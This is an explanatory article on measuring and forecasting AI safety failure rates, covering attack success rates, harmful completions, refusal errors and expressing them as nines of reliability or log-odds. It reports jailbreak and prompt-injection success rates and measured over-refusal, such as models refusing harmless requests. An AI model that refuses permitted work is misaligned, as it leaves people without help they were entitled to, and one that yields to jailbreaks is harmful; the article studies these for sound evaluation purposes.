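# Measuring and forecasting the safety failure rates of AI models in nines of reliability

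## Safety failures, their rates and the counting of nines

The safety failure rate of an AI model is the share of trials in which the model does something that its developer or an outside assessor has defined as a safety failure, such as giving harmful help or refusing a harmless request. A trial can be a single response, a conversation or a whole task. For large language models, some of these rates are now so low that percentages are awkward to read. Over a million responses, a model that behaves safely in 99.9% of them fails about 1,000 times and one that does so in 99.999% fails about 10 times, though both percentages look close to perfect. Engineers have long counted the nines in such figures, so the first model has three nines of safety and the second has five.

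### Attack success, harmful completions and refusal errors

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a forbidden behaviour, for a stated set of attacks and number of tries. Suppose a bank hires testers to try to make its support chatbot reveal another customer's balance. If 6 of their 200 attempts work, the rate is 3%.

The harmful-completion rate is the share of responses to a stated distribution of requests that a grader (the person or model deciding what counts as a failure) judges harmful. The requests don't have to be attacks. If 10,000 people ask how much of a painkiller they can take and 2 of the responses recommend a dangerous dose, the rate is 0.02%.

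A refusal error occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. For example, a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process, and the model declines because the question mentions killing. The refusal error rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

It makes sense to read harmful completions and refusal errors together, since a model that refused everything would never complete a harmful request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both rates, measured on single requests in seven languages. Through the developers' interface, with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the model gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the consumer site claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety guidance, the same underlying model gave harmful responses to 0.47% of harmful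 requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

### The event, the denominator and the inputs

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a failure. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test strictly, and many of the Fable 5.1 replies it flagged discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have reported a lower failure rate for the same replies. Reported refusal rates vary more. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gives a refusal-error rate of 0.01% without a system prompt. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites outside tests in which the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions and about 35% of the tasks in a test of long assignments. These figures are compatible because the outside testers used different questions and also counted requests that the product's safeguards diverted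 to another model, while Anthropic ran its test with those safeguards off.

The denominator matters as much. Take a model that fails once per 10,000 responses, and a conversation of 20 responses. If failures strike independently, the chance of at least one in the conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20 ≈ 0.0020,

or about one conversation in 500. Someone who holds one such conversation every day for a year receives 7,300 responses, and the chance of meeting at least one failure in that user-year is about 52%. So the same model has a failure rate of 0.01%, 0.2% or 52%, depending on the unit. Independence is a strong assumption here. If failures came in clumps, so that in any conversation either all 20 responses failed or none did, the rate per conversation would stay at 0.01%. It cannot rise above 0.2% however the failures fall.

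Published figures can shift by more than this arithmetic implies, because changing the unit often changes the inputs too. In Anthropic's child-safety tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 points) of conversations. If each response had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a conversation would need about 174 responses to reach a 16% chance of failure, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In the conversations, a language model played the user, with instructions to steer towards a harmful outcome, and graders applied a different rubric.

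Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that work, whereas most studies compute the share of attack goals reached within the number of tries the study allowed. They discuss a comparison in which one method scored 31% with a single response per goal and another scored 89% with the best of 392. A goal with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses, so the two scores measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses this by stating the number of attempts allowed. In its test against attackers who adapt over several turns, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*.

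A model's failure rate also depends on its inputs. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the mix of demands that a system meets in use, each with its frequency. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the idea to language models and concludes that two people using the same model can face different failure rates. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% the first kind and 10% the second would see errors in about 13% of cases. If the proportions were reversed, the error rate would be about 41%. Developers acknowledge that the results of safety tests also depend on the inputs. OpenAI built its main set of test conversations around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production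 traffic".

A test can also err in the other direction by including requests that were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high "attack success rate" on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. They recommend writing down before testing what counts as success, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and under what conditions attackers work.

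Zhao gives an example of a complete claim. A company accepts a given version of a customer-support chatbot, for a given population of customers, only if the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the rate of serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. The threshold is invented, but the claim specifies an event, a denominator and a distribution of inputs, and it would no longer apply if the model changed.

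### Which prompt arrives, and which answer the model samples

A failure rate reflects two sources of chance. The first is which prompts arrive, since some are riskier than others and nobody knows which will come next. The second is how a language model writes. It repeatedly computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and draws one at random, so it can answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next.

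Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate the two by fixing the prompt. The per-prompt failure probability, which they call the elicitation probability, is the chance that a freshly sampled answer to one fixed prompt *x* is a failure. Write it *p*(*x*). To estimate it, one samples many answers to *x* and counts. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts which seem to produce only refusals have a small probability above zero. The overall failure rate is then the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs:

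*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) · *p*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the share of traffic that consists of prompt *x*.

Models with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in how their failures are spread across prompts. For example, model A might fail with probability 0.0001 on every prompt, while model B fails 10% of the time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. Both average one failure in 10,000 responses. But if a person sends the same prompt twenty times, the chance of at least one failure is 0.2% with model A, while with model B it is 88% for the bad prompts and zero for the rest.

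Real models seem to lie closer to B, at least in the cases researchers have studied. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated around 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by swapping names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. These are arithmetic errors, and harmful completions may not cluster as tightly, but Jones and colleagues also report that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

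The spread in per-prompt probabilities matters most when somebody can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models, varying the settings that control sampling randomness. The average success rate for one response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The probability of success fell for many prompts, but for more prompts it rose from practically zero to slightly above it. As a result, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose.

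### From failure rates to nines

If *p* is the failure rate, the number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀ *p*, or equivalently *p* = 10^(−*k*).

Each further nine divides the failure rate by ten. Halving the failure rate adds about 0.3 nines, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. Going from 99% to 99.5% reliability therefore raises the count from 2 nines to about 2.3.

| Safe outcomes | Failure rate | One failure in | Nines |
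|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 2.0 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 200 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 99.98% | 0.02% | 5,000 | 3.7 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 6.0 |

The practice of counting nines comes from metallurgy and computing. Dealers describe silver that is 99.9% pure as "three nines fine", and the best refining processes bring gold to five nines. Operators of computer services count nines of availability in the same way, and five nines allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. Conventions vary for values that fall between whole nines. Some people write 99.5% as "two nines five", or 2N5, which is easy to mistake for 2.5 nines, although the logarithmic count is 2.3 nines.

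The denominator for silver is the mass of the bar, and for a computer service it is time. Risk has no such natural denominator, which was one of the complications when the mathematician Terence Tao proposed measuring it in nines on his blog in October 2021. Tao's *Nines of safety: a proposed unit of measurement of risk* (2021) applies the formula to the chance of avoiding death, accident or illness. He stresses that the result depends on how many people face the risk and for how long. He objects to percentages because their meaning changes with the context. Survival rates of 98% and 99% look alike, although one carries twice the risk of the other, a gap of 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01 nines. He rounds to a tenth of a nine because the underlying probabilities are seldom known more precisely.

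Tao also gives a rule of thumb that doing a risky thing *m* times independently reduces the number of nines by about log₁₀ *m*. For twenty responses the reduction is 1.3, which takes the model with four nines per response to 2.7 per conversation, in agreement with the one in 500 above. He warns against relying on this rule, and gives the example of a workforce in which some workers never fail at a task and the others always do. Repeating the task with one randomly chosen worker never lowers the number of nines, because the result depends only on which worker was chosen. With prompts in place of workers, this is an extreme form of model B.

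Converting published results to nines is often instructive. OpenAI reports that robustness to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. This gain of 3.6 percentage points is an eighteenfold reduction in failures and raises reliability from 1.4 nines to 2.7. Even specialists can make mistakes when they don't use the logarithm. The introduction to Kim and colleagues' paper describes the gap between three and five nines as one order of magnitude, but it is two, as the accompanying example of 1,000 failures against 10 shows. Nines are poorly suited to rates near 50%, where the logarithm of the odds works better.

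### Independent trials, and why benchmark averages run out

Most statistical work on failure rates starts from the binomial model, in which each of *n* trials fails independently with the same probability *p*. The number of failures then has mean *np* and standard deviation √(*np*(1 − *p*)), and the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, then 10,000 trials produce one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. According to Zhao, the model applies only if the trials are drawn independently from the same operational profile, the system stays unchanged and starts afresh each time, and the grader is accurate.

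If each trial draws a new prompt and samples one answer, the number of failures is binomial with the average failure rate for both model A and model B, even if failure rates differ between prompts. The binomial model no longer holds when prompts are reused. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts and samples 100 answers to each, which again gives 10,000 responses. Because the tester has drawn only 100 prompts, there is a 90% chance with model B that none of them is bad and the tester records no failures.

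Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models, run into this limit quickly. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary use, a model with five nines gets a perfect score 99% of the time. A model with three nines, which fails a hundred times as often, still gets one 37% of the time. Kim and colleagues had to use far larger pools of questions to tell such models apart. On one family of problems, gpt-oss-20b failed at a rate of 0.0254% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 0.0614%. They counted a failure when the majority of 16 sampled answers was wrong or there was a tie. An ordinary accuracy table would show both models above 99.9%.

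Most benchmarks are not random samples of real use. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing to decide whether a system is fit for service, and compares them to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor returns to the manoeuvres the pupil gets wrong, so mistakes made in lessons are a poor guide to the pupil's accident rate. Removing many faults may also barely reduce the failure rate. In an older study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

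Even a benchmark with the right mix of requests would be small next to the traffic it represents. According to Jones and colleagues, typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions of queries a day. At four nines per response, a billion responses contain about 100,000 failures, but a test of 1,000 prompts would most likely find none. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that accuracy on a dataset does not express the uncertainty about whether a model will operate without failure in future.

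## Choosing between linear, logarithmic and log-odds scales

A failure rate of 0.1% equals three nines, and its log-odds are almost exactly −3. These are three ways to write one test result, but they lead to different charts, different averages and sometimes different rankings of models. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, so a model that fails in 10% of trials has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the base-10 logarithm of that ratio:

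*L* = log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Failure rate | Nines | Log-odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.00 | −0.95 |
| 1% | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| 0.001% | 5.00 | −5.00 |

With the sign flipped, log-odds and nines agree closely for any failure rate below about 1%. They differ by exactly −log₁₀(1 − *p*), which is 0.004 at a failure rate of 1%, far less than the tenth of a nine to which Tao rounds. The difference grows to 0.05 at 10%, 0.30 at 50% and 1 at 90%. So a jailbreak that works 90% of the time and one that works 50% of the time are only a quarter of a nine apart, on a scale where 0.001% is five nines. In log-odds they are 0.95 apart, the same distance as between 50% and 10%.

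### Expected harm and ratios

The main argument for plain percentages is that harm is proportional to them. If a model answers *N* requests, fails at rate *p* and does harm *h* on average with each failure, the expected harm is *N* · *p* · *h*. Averaging the failure rates for different parts of the traffic, weighted by volume, also gives the correct overall rate. Suppose a model answers 800,000 general questions a day with a failure rate of 0.1% and 200,000 medical questions with a failure rate of 2%. It fails 800 + 4,000 = 4,800 times a day, which is 0.48% of the total, or 2.3 nines. Averaging the nines instead (3.0 and 1.7, with the same weights) gives 2.7, which is too high.

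A gain of one nine doesn't show how many failures were prevented or how harmful they were. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% adds one nine and prevents 90,000 failures per million requests. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% also adds one nine but prevents only 900. A developer who can make only one of these improvements, and who thinks all the failures are equally bad, should choose the first. The second is better if the rarer failures are more than a hundred times as harmful, for instance if they give real help with a pathogen while the common ones are merely rude.

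Small failure rates are almost invisible on a linear percentage scale. On a bar chart 10 centimetres tall that runs from 0 to 100%, a rate of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre high and a rate of 0.01% is a hundredth. A logarithmic axis shows that tenfold difference as clearly as the one between 10% and 1%. A tenfold lower rate also means a tenth as many expected failures at any given volume of traffic, which a developer often can't predict when running the tests. Some safeguards also reduce failures by a fixed proportion. A filter that catches nine in ten harmful responses adds one nine of reliability, whether the model fails 10% of the time or 0.1%.

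A single judgement can draw on both the ratio and the difference between two failure rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* discusses an older Anthropic model that refused 0.23% of harmless requests, against 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The commentary calls the rate "importantly worse", but then acceptable because the refusals were confined to potentially sensitive topics. The rate was 4.6 times that of Sonnet 4.5, a loss of about 0.7 nines, which amounts to 18 more refusals per 10,000 harmless requests. Someone training the next model would want to know the ratio, while a customer probably cares more about the difference.

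### Log-odds for attacks that often succeed

Log-odds treat failure and success symmetrically, since swapping the two only flips the sign. This helps when an evaluator tests both weak and strong attacks on the same model, because a scale of nines spreads out the attacks that nearly always fail but bunches together those that nearly always work. Attacks that succeed 90% and 99% of the time differ by only 0.04 nines, but by 1.04 in log-odds. That difference matters to the defender, since the model withstands one attempt in 10 in the first case and one in 100 in the second.

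Many published results fall in the range where nines are of little use. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used adversarial prompts in ten areas of safety and found that the average share of safe responses ranged from 86.2% for the best model to 52.4% for the worst. These shares equal 0.86 and 0.32 nines. The base-10 log-odds of a safe response are 0.80 and 0.04, so the worst model's odds were close to even. The percentages are easy enough to read that there is no strong reason to convert them.

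The better argument for log-odds comes from regression, which fits an equation to predict the failure rate from features such as the kind of attack. Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, and nines can't go below 0, so a straight line fitted on either scale can predict impossible values. Log-odds have no limit in either direction, so every prediction converts back to a possible rate. Suppose a technique multiplies the odds of failure by ten, which adds 1 to the base-10 log-odds. A failure rate of 0.1% becomes 0.99%, 10% becomes 53%, and 50% becomes 91%. Subtracting one nine instead gives almost the same result at 0.1%, but it turns 50% into 500%.

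Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* analysis uses log-odds in this way. It covers 81 language models and 400 harmful requests, with a classifier judging each of the 32,400 responses safe or unsafe. The lab fits a Rasch model, a method from educational testing, which here gives each language model an ability θ and each request a difficulty *z*. The log-odds of a safe response are then θ − *z*, which lets the analysis separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the requests it was given. These are natural logarithms, so an increase of one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and equals 0.43 on the base-10 scale.

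The assumption that a single shift in log-odds describes all requests needs to be tested against data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* analysis fits the same equation to responses from a test that mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. The lab fitted the equation to 80% of the responses and checked it on the rest. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out response, the equation assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the equation ranks responses well, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate, least of all at four or five nines. A single θ also doesn't distinguish excessive refusal from excessive compliance, because models with these opposite faults can get different prompts wrong and receive the same score.

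### Averages over categories

Developers usually test several categories of harm, such as weapons, self-harm and fraud, and then want one number. If they average the nines, they are taking the geometric mean of the failure rates without saying so:

average nines = −log₁₀ (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so averaging a model's nines always makes it look at least as safe as its average failure rate does. The two means can differ greatly. For example, across four categories with equal traffic, an uneven model might fail 0.001% of the time in three categories and 10% in the fourth, while an even model fails 0.1% of the time in all four.

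| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Nines in each category | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Average of the nines | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average failure rate | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Nines of the average failure rate | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The uneven model fails 25 times as often, but looks ten times safer when the nines are averaged. Rewarding a developer for raising this average could also favor improvements that prevent few failures. Reducing the failure rate in one of the strong categories from 0.001% to 0.0001% would raise the uneven model's average by 0.25 and prevent about two failures per million requests. Halving the failure rate in the weak category would prevent 12,500 failures per million requests but raise the average by only 0.08.

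Averaging the rates fixes this, but it can hide a high failure rate in a rare category. If a category makes up one request in 10,000 and the model fails on half of them, the category adds only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate, even if it is the most dangerous one. Weighting categories by severity helps if people can agree on the weights, and publishing the worst category's rate next to the average helps even if they can't.

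Some leaderboards use a harmonic mean so that a weak result lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary mean. HiveTrace does this for tests of content filters, combining the share of safe content that a filter passes with the share of harmful content that it catches. For shares of 99% and 50%, the harmonic mean is 66% and the ordinary mean is 74.5%. When both shares are high, the two means are almost equal. For 99.9% and 99%, they are 99.448% and 99.45%, even though one error rate is ten times the other. A harmonic mean is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a very bad result, but it doesn't show when one share has one nine fewer than the other.

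### Zero failures

A test with no failures can't be placed on a scale of nines, because the scale is logarithmic and a failure rate of zero would be infinitely many nines. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 made no refusal errors when tested without a system prompt. Infinite nines would be an unreasonable estimate, since a fallible model will often pass a short test by luck. It would also give a model with no failures in 100 trials the same score as one with none in a million.

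Log-odds have the same difficulty at both 0% and 100%. In the HarmBench analysis, one of the 81 models received the same verdict on every request, and Stanford AIMS Lab reports its ability score as unbounded. Any average that includes such a score is also infinite. The usual remedy is to plot a limit instead of the estimate. With no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, so the chart can show an arrow that starts at 2.5 nines and points towards lower failure rates. A linear chart can show 0%, but readers may then conclude that the model never fails.

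### Harmful completions and refusal errors on one chart

A model can usually reduce its harmful completions by refusing more, so a gain in nines on harmful requests may come with more refusals of harmless ones. Engineers of detection systems have long faced the same problem. Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones. Each threshold produces a pair of error rates, and the pairs form a curve.

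If both axes are linear, the curves of good systems all crowd into one corner of the chart. In 1997 researchers who compared speaker-recognition systems introduced the detection error trade-off curve to solve this. They kept the two error rates as axes and stretched the axes near zero. The position of a rate *p* on each axis is

*z* = Φ⁻¹(*p*),

the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. A rate of 50% is at 0, 10% at −1.28, 1% at −2.33 and 0.1% at −3.09. The stretching is gentler than with logarithms. Going from 10% to 1% covers 1.04 units, while going from 0.1% to 0.01% covers 0.63. If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve, the trade-off curve becomes a straight line, and better systems have lines closer to the corner where both errors are rare.

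A lenient model might give harmful responses to 1% of harmful requests and refuse 1% of harmless ones, while a strict model gives harmful responses to 0.1% and refuses 6%. The strict model is one nine better on harmful requests. On the stretched axes, the lenient model is at (−2.33, −2.33) and the strict model is at (−3.09, −1.55). Both pairs add up to about −4.65, so if the two bell curves have equal width, the models lie on the same line and the strict model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The lenient model's developer could then match the strict model's rates by lowering the threshold for refusal. A model with rates of 0.1% and 1% would be better than either at telling the two kinds of request apart.

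The curve shows which trade-offs are available, but choosing among them requires counts. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. The lenient model completes 10 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 9,990 of the harmless ones, while the strict model completes 1 and wrongly refuses 59,940. Choosing the strict model therefore prevents nine harmful completions but adds 49,950 wrongful refusals, or 5,550 for each harmful completion prevented. That many refusals might be justified to prevent help with biological weapons, but would not be justified to prevent mild insults.

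Anthropic accepted blocking legitimate biology requests because misuse in that field could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Small classifiers flag protected biology tasks, and the system sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. An 85% cut reduces the number of blocks by a factor of nearly seven, or 0.8 nines. That ratio is equally consistent with a more accurate classifier and a merely more permissive one. To tell which, one also needs the rate at which harmful requests get through before and after the change.

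Trade-off curves describe large language models less well than filters, because most of these models have no single threshold to adjust. A developer can still get several points by changing the system prompt. Fable 5.1's error rates with and without the claude.ai system prompt are two points on a rough trade-off curve, but the model made no refusal errors without the prompt, so that point would be infinitely far away on a logarithmic or log-odds axis. The system prompt may also have helped the model recognise harmful requests, in which case the two points belong to different curves.

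### How indexes and system cards report rates

Most current practice uses linear scales. *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces a safety index built from five tests. The index is a weighted mean of the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and the percentage of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The harmful requests cover only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

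In a weighted mean of percentages, a point gained on one component always offsets the same number of points lost on another. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals carried two-thirds of the weight. A model that went from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 99.99% would cut its failures a hundredfold but gain only 0.66 points, which a two-point drop in its answers to harmless requests would cancel. Whatever the real weights, those two extra nines can't add a full point, so the index separates models that fail often from those that seldom fail better than it ranks the safest ones. Some of the differences may also come from the surrounding product, because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers.

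The industry consortium MLCommons also uses linear rates to measure how well models withstand jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the resilience gap as the share of safe responses to ordinary test prompts minus the share when known jailbreaks are applied, with the same graders both times. Subtraction gives the number of extra failures directly, but it can equate very different systems:

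| | Safe share, ordinary prompts | Safe share, under attack | Resilience gap | Rise in failure rate | Nines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 99.9% | 89.9% | 10 points | 101-fold | 2.0 |
| Weak system | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 1.3-fold | 0.1 |

In both invented systems, the attacks cause 100 extra failures per 1,000 prompts. They undo nearly all of the strong system's protection, but the weak system had little protection to begin with. A system that never responded safely would have a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the baseline. Goel and colleagues report it alongside the grades for ordinary and attacked prompts. They also suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before release, so that an average does not hide a weak category.

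MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades systems in five bands, from poor to excellent, based on how they compare with a reference group of models. Coarse bands make small errors by the grader less important, but they treat all systems within a band as equal. The benchmark warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the grader and variation between a system's responses to the same prompt.

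System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give more detail. The September 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra state many rates as percentages with two decimals. (Newer models followed in November, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).) Anthropic's summaries report the two kinds of error together. For the model underlying Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that refusal errors were rare but undesirable responses to single harmful requests were somewhat more common than with recent Claude models. For Claude Opus 5, it reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest refusal-error rates of any recent model.

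Two decimal places are enough for a rate of 5.33% but too few for very low rates. Claude Fable 5's refusal-error rate of 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding, or 4.3 to 3.8 nines. Reporting the number of failures and trials would remove the ambiguity.

Error bars that are symmetric in percentage points become lopsided in nines. Fable 5.1's failure rate in the child-safety conversations is 16%, plus or minus 6 points, so it ranges from 10% to 22%. In nines, the estimate is 0.8 and the range is 0.66 to 1.0, so the bar is longer on the safe side. The lopsidedness grows as rates fall. A failure rate of 0.1% with a margin of 0.1 points would range from 2.7 nines to infinity, which is a sign that a symmetric margin was the wrong way to express the uncertainty.

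OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* says the company introduced a harder set of conversations because its standard tests had become relatively saturated, meaning that models scored near the top. The main measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. Harder prompts raise failure rates enough that percentages are readable and a modest number of trials will find failures, but the results don't translate into nines of safety in ordinary use. The reasoning setting also affects how well test results represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that covers the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest.

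### Objections to nines

A common objection to logarithmic scales is that most people misread them. Someone who hears that one model has three nines and another has four may conclude that the second is a third safer, when it fails a tenth as often. Many people still don't realise that one extra unit of earthquake magnitude means waves ten times as large, despite decades of news coverage. Fractional values are even harder to interpret, and few readers can say what 2.6 nines means.

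This objection seems right for a general audience. "One conversation in 400 goes wrong" is clearer than 2.6 nines, and it includes the unit. A chart can spare readers the logarithms by labelling its logarithmic axis "1 in 100", "1 in 1,000" and so on. Specialists can learn to convert fractional nines quickly, because each additional 0.3 nines roughly halves the failure rate, so 2.6 nines is 1% halved twice, or 0.25%. Log-odds are harder to explain than nines because people easily mistake odds for rates. An attack that raises a failure rate from 50% to 91% multiplies the odds by ten but less than doubles the rate.

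Nines convey more than a phrase like "ten times safer", which describes the same change as one extra nine but leaves out the starting point. A model that improved from 50% failures to 5% would be ten times safer and still unfit for most purposes. A number of nines gives the level, and the difference between two such numbers gives the ratio between their failure rates. Nines also make successive changes easier to follow, because the gains add. If three updates cut the failure rate by factors of 2, 5 and 3, the gains of about 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 nines add up to about 1.5, a thirtyfold reduction.

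"One failure in 10,000" also gives a level, and anyone can understand it. Nines have a fairly small advantage over that phrase, mostly in charts, tables and calculations with many rates. A more serious worry is that nines measure only the probability of failure. Two models with four nines can fail with very different consequences, and a tidy number may discourage people from asking about them. Percentages have the same defect, but they have to be multiplied by something else before they look like a measure of safety, whereas "four nines of safety" sounds complete.

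### Which scale for which purpose

| Purpose | Scale | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating harm or deciding where to spend effort | Linear rates or counts | Traffic and severity |
| Comparing models or versions with failure rates below about 1% | Nines, or rates on a logarithmic axis | The rates themselves and the worst category |
| Comparing weak and strong attacks, or fitting a regression | Log-odds | Predictions converted back to percentages |
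| Comparing how well models separate harmful from harmless requests | Both error rates on stretched axes | The share of traffic that is harmful |
| Informing the public | "One in *N*" | What counts as one trial |

The choice of scale matters little for failure rates between 1% and 10%, and percentages are the simplest. Whatever the scale, a developer who publishes the number of failures and trials in each category lets readers convert the result to another scale and see when a difference of half a nine depends on two or three failures.

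## How failure rates combine, and how many nines are needed

Converting a failure rate per trial into one for a whole task, a day's traffic or a year of use is simple if the trials are independent. The result can be wrong by several nines if we assume independence when they aren't.

### Many steps and many messages

Since *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of at least one failure is

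*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*) ≈ *np*.

The first approximation is accurate only when *p* is small, and the second only when *np* is small as well. The product *np* is the expected number of failures, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. Even if the failures are not independent, *P* is never larger than *np*, because adding up the *n* separate chances counts a run with two failures twice.

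An agent is a model that carries out a task through a long series of actions. If an agent has four nines per step, then over 1,000 steps *np* is 0.1 and the exact chance of at least one failure is 9.5%. That is about one nine per task, in line with Tao's rule of thumb. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one failure rises to 63%. To get three nines on the 1,000-step task, the agent would need six nines per step.

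The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a "march of nines", in which each further nine takes roughly as much engineering effort as the one before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses this idea to estimate how often a person must check an agent's work. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, and each unsupervised stretch must succeed with probability *R*, the longest stretch is log *R* / log *s* steps, rounded down. For *R* = 90%, that is 10 steps at two nines and 1,053 at four. By this formula, each added nine makes checks about ten times rarer, which is a good return if each nine really takes the same effort. The paper's conclusion that checks become less frequent only logarithmically as agents improve does not match its own formula.

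A chat service that handles 2 billion messages a day and fails on one in a million will fail about 2,000 times a day. The chance of a day without failures is e^(−2000), which is effectively zero. To keep the chance of any failure in a day to 5%, the service would need 10.6 nines per message. At this volume, it makes more sense to estimate the number and severity of failures than the chance of having at least one.

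### When failures cluster

The expected number of failures is *np* whether or not the trials are independent, but dependence can greatly change the chance of having none. Suppose a smaller service handles a million messages a day with the same failure rate, and so averages one failure a day. If failures are independent, 37% of days have none. If they come in batches of 100, perhaps because a popular app keeps sending one bad prompt, a batch arrives about once in 100 days and 99% of days have none. Someone who watched the service for a month would probably see no failures and think it much safer than it is.

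Clustering should also let agents finish more long tasks without an error than the formula predicts, since the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴ ≈ 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. The paper attributes the shortfall to positive correlation between errors, but correlation at an unchanged average error rate makes flawless runs more common, so later steps or longer tasks must also have been riskier. Across all ten models, the average completion rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is still above the predicted 0.763⁴ ≈ 34%. Differences in skill between the models explain part of that gap.

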